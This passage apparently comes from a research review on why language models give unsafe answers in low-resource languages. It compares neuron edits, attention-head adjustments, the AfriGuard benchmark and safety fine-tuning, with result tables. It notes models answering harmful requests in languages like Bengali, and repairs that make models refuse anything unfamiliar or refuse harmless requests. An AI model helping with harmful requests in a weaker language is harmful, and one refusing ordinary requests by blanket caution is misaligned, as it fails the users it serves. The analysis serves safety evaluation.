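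This makes the method a better test of the cause than training, which could improve the model's comprehension of Bengali. The edit can only amplify a difference that earlier layers already represent, though that difference might be a single alarming word. If the edit restored refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones, the model must already have distinguished the two.

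Liang and colleagues tested seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. Another model labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The unsafe rates before and after the edit, in per cent, were:

| Model | English | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9 → 0.0 | 47.6 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 46.0 | 34.8 → 36.7 |
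| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.9 → 1.3 | 25.2 → 10.9 | 35.1 → 20.8 | 12.5 → 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.5 → 4.5 | 25.9 → 4.8 | 50.2 → 35.8 | 31.9 → 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 → 1.0 | 12.5 → 2.9 | 31.3 → 19.2 | 15.3 → 7.7 |

In all seven models, the unsafe rate fell by a smaller proportion in Bengali than in Japanese, although the researchers say the gains are particularly pronounced in low-resource languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the edit removed 77% of the unsafe answers in Japanese and 39% in Bengali. In both Llama models, the unsafe rate in Hebrew rose slightly. We would expect these results if part of the problem in Bengali and Hebrew lies before the edited neurons, where the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The edit may also fit some languages better than others.

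The main results don't include refusal rates for harmful or harmless requests, or any test of whether the models understood them. Average scores for maths and general knowledge across languages barely changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, maths went from 32.0 to 31.6 and general knowledge from 49.4 to 49.2. General comprehension therefore probably didn't improve, which favours the explanation that the models had lacked a link between understanding a harmful request and refusing it. But the answers that became safe might be refusals, vague replies or replies on another subject.

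The unsafe rate reveals little here, because an edit that damages the model can lower it about as much as one that doesn't. In one of the researchers' own checks, on Llama-3.2-1B, the full method lowered the average unsafe rate from 28.3% to 17.5% and kept the maths score at about 18. When they left out one of the sets of examples that guide the edit, the unsafe rate was almost the same, at 17.3%, but the maths score dropped to 11.

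### Adjusting attention heads

*Soteria* (2025) also changes a limited set of parameters, selected for their role in particular languages. These belong to attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. The version for all languages together changes only the most significant half of the heads that matter in a majority of languages. On XSafety and other tests, the adjusted models gave fewer unsafe answers in both high- and low-resource languages.

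These models understand English well, so the improvement in English, a high-resource language, can't have come from better comprehension. The adjustment must suppress harmful answers in some other way, and it may do the same in low-resource languages, whatever made the models unsafe there.

Comparing the shared heads with heads chosen for one language would be more informative. If the shared heads worked equally well in every language, the model would probably be failing at the same step in each. If Swahili improved only with heads chosen for Swahili, the fault would more likely be in how the model handles Swahili. Even then, a lower unsafe rate wouldn't show whether the model understood the requests. The rate could also fall because the model linked harmful requests to refusal more reliably, became more cautious in general, or wrote worse answers.

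### Refusing and merely failing to help

The scoring in *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem directly. The paper's data set covers English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. A language model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, with two harmful and two harmless requests for each, and native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. Harmful and harmless requests share a scenario, so topic alone is a poor clue to harm. In one Swahili scenario about fake fundraising for refugees, for example, one harmless request is for instructions on registering a charity and a harmful one is for help with the fraud.

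A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorts the answers by behaviour. An answer to a harmful request counts as an appropriate refusal or redirection only if it shows that the answering model recognised the specific problem and set a boundary or offered something safe. A general warning isn't enough. If the answer is harmless only because it is incoherent, off-topic, incomplete or in the wrong language, the judge labels it *incidental non-assistance*. Other labels cover harmful help, useful answers to harmless requests, unjustified refusals of harmless requests, and unclear cases.

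The repetitive answers about a black picture that Malik and colleagues counted as safe would be incidental non-assistance here. The judge also scores safety and language quality separately, so a clumsy but clear refusal can still earn a high safety score. Average scores out of 100 for some of the models were:

| Model | Safety: African languages | Safety: English | Language quality: African languages | Language quality: English |
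|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Models that wrote worse in the African languages also handled safety worse. Incidental non-assistance, where a model fails to help with a harmful request by accident rather than by refusing, was frequent, though rare in the strongest closed model. Azime and colleagues warn that a test that ignores language quality may overestimate safety.

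Reviewers checked 450 judgements in each of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba and agreed with the behaviour label for 90% to 96% of them. They saw the judge's label before accepting or rejecting it, which probably made agreement higher than it would have been if they had labelled the answers themselves.

The label still can't show whether a model missed the harm or recognized it but couldn't write a refusal. *AfriGuard* tests this separately by asking the model only whether a request is safe or unsafe. This requires almost no writing, but it is easier than stating what the user wants, as models had to do in the web-page study.

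### Training on AfriGuard

Azime and colleagues then trained several small models on 46,306 examples, which included helpful answers to harmless requests as well as refusals. "Plain" training used only requests and answers. "Structured" training also taught the model to state whether the request was safe and what kind of risk it posed before answering. The scores in the African languages were:

| Model | Training | Safety | Language quality |
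|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Earth | Before | 50.3 | 35.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Plain | 68.7 | 47.3 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Structured | 66.4 | 46.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5-4B | Before | 50.5 | 39.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5-4B | Plain | 73.9 | 55.0 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5-4B | Structured | 38.5 | 19.1 |

Where the scores rose, fewer answers failed to help only by accident, and more were real refusals or redirections. Tiny Aya's recognition also improved with plain training, as its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe requests in the African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. Recognition, writing and safety improved together, so any of the three could have been holding the model back.

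Plain training raised AfriqueQwen's safety score in the African languages by 23 points, but its ability to tell safe from unsafe requests improved mainly in English. Of these repairs, this one comes closest to improving refusal without improving recognition. However, the model's writing also improved by 16 points, so it may have recognised many of the harmful requests before the training but been unable to write a refusal.

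Structured training had almost the opposite effect on AfriqueQwen. The model got better at naming the kind of risk and somewhat better at telling safe from unsafe requests, yet its safety score fell by 12 points. Better recognition evidently doesn't guarantee better refusals, though the format of the training may partly explain the drop. In the recognition test, the model kept starting its output with the label it had learned to write, even when instructed to do something else.

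### Repairs that bypass the cause

A repair can succeed without correcting the original fault. For example, Aziz and colleagues restored refusals without training by adding a signal that could make a model refuse even a request it hadn't understood. Training can do the same by teaching a model to refuse any request that looks unfamiliar. Such training would increase refusals in Kurdish whether the model had missed the harm or noticed it and helped anyway.

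A repair can also lower the unsafe rate by making the model worse at a language, and English tests wouldn't reveal this. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, ordinary training on safety examples left Qwen2.5-7B's maths score at about 91% in English but cut its score from 76.8% to 25.2% in Thai and from 66.4% to 29.2% in Bengali. A model that can no longer understand a Thai maths problem may not understand a harmful Thai request either.

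Testing a repair on a model whose fault is already known can show how much the repair reveals about the cause. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) does part of this by removing a model's refusal mechanism and then retraining the model in 12 European languages. If the model understands those languages well, its known fault is the missing refusal mechanism. Researchers could apply the same repair to a model that refuses reliably in English but barely reads the target language. If refusals rose equally in both models, the repair's success would not help identify the cause. If they rose only in the model whose refusal mechanism had been removed, the same repair could help diagnose the fault in other models.
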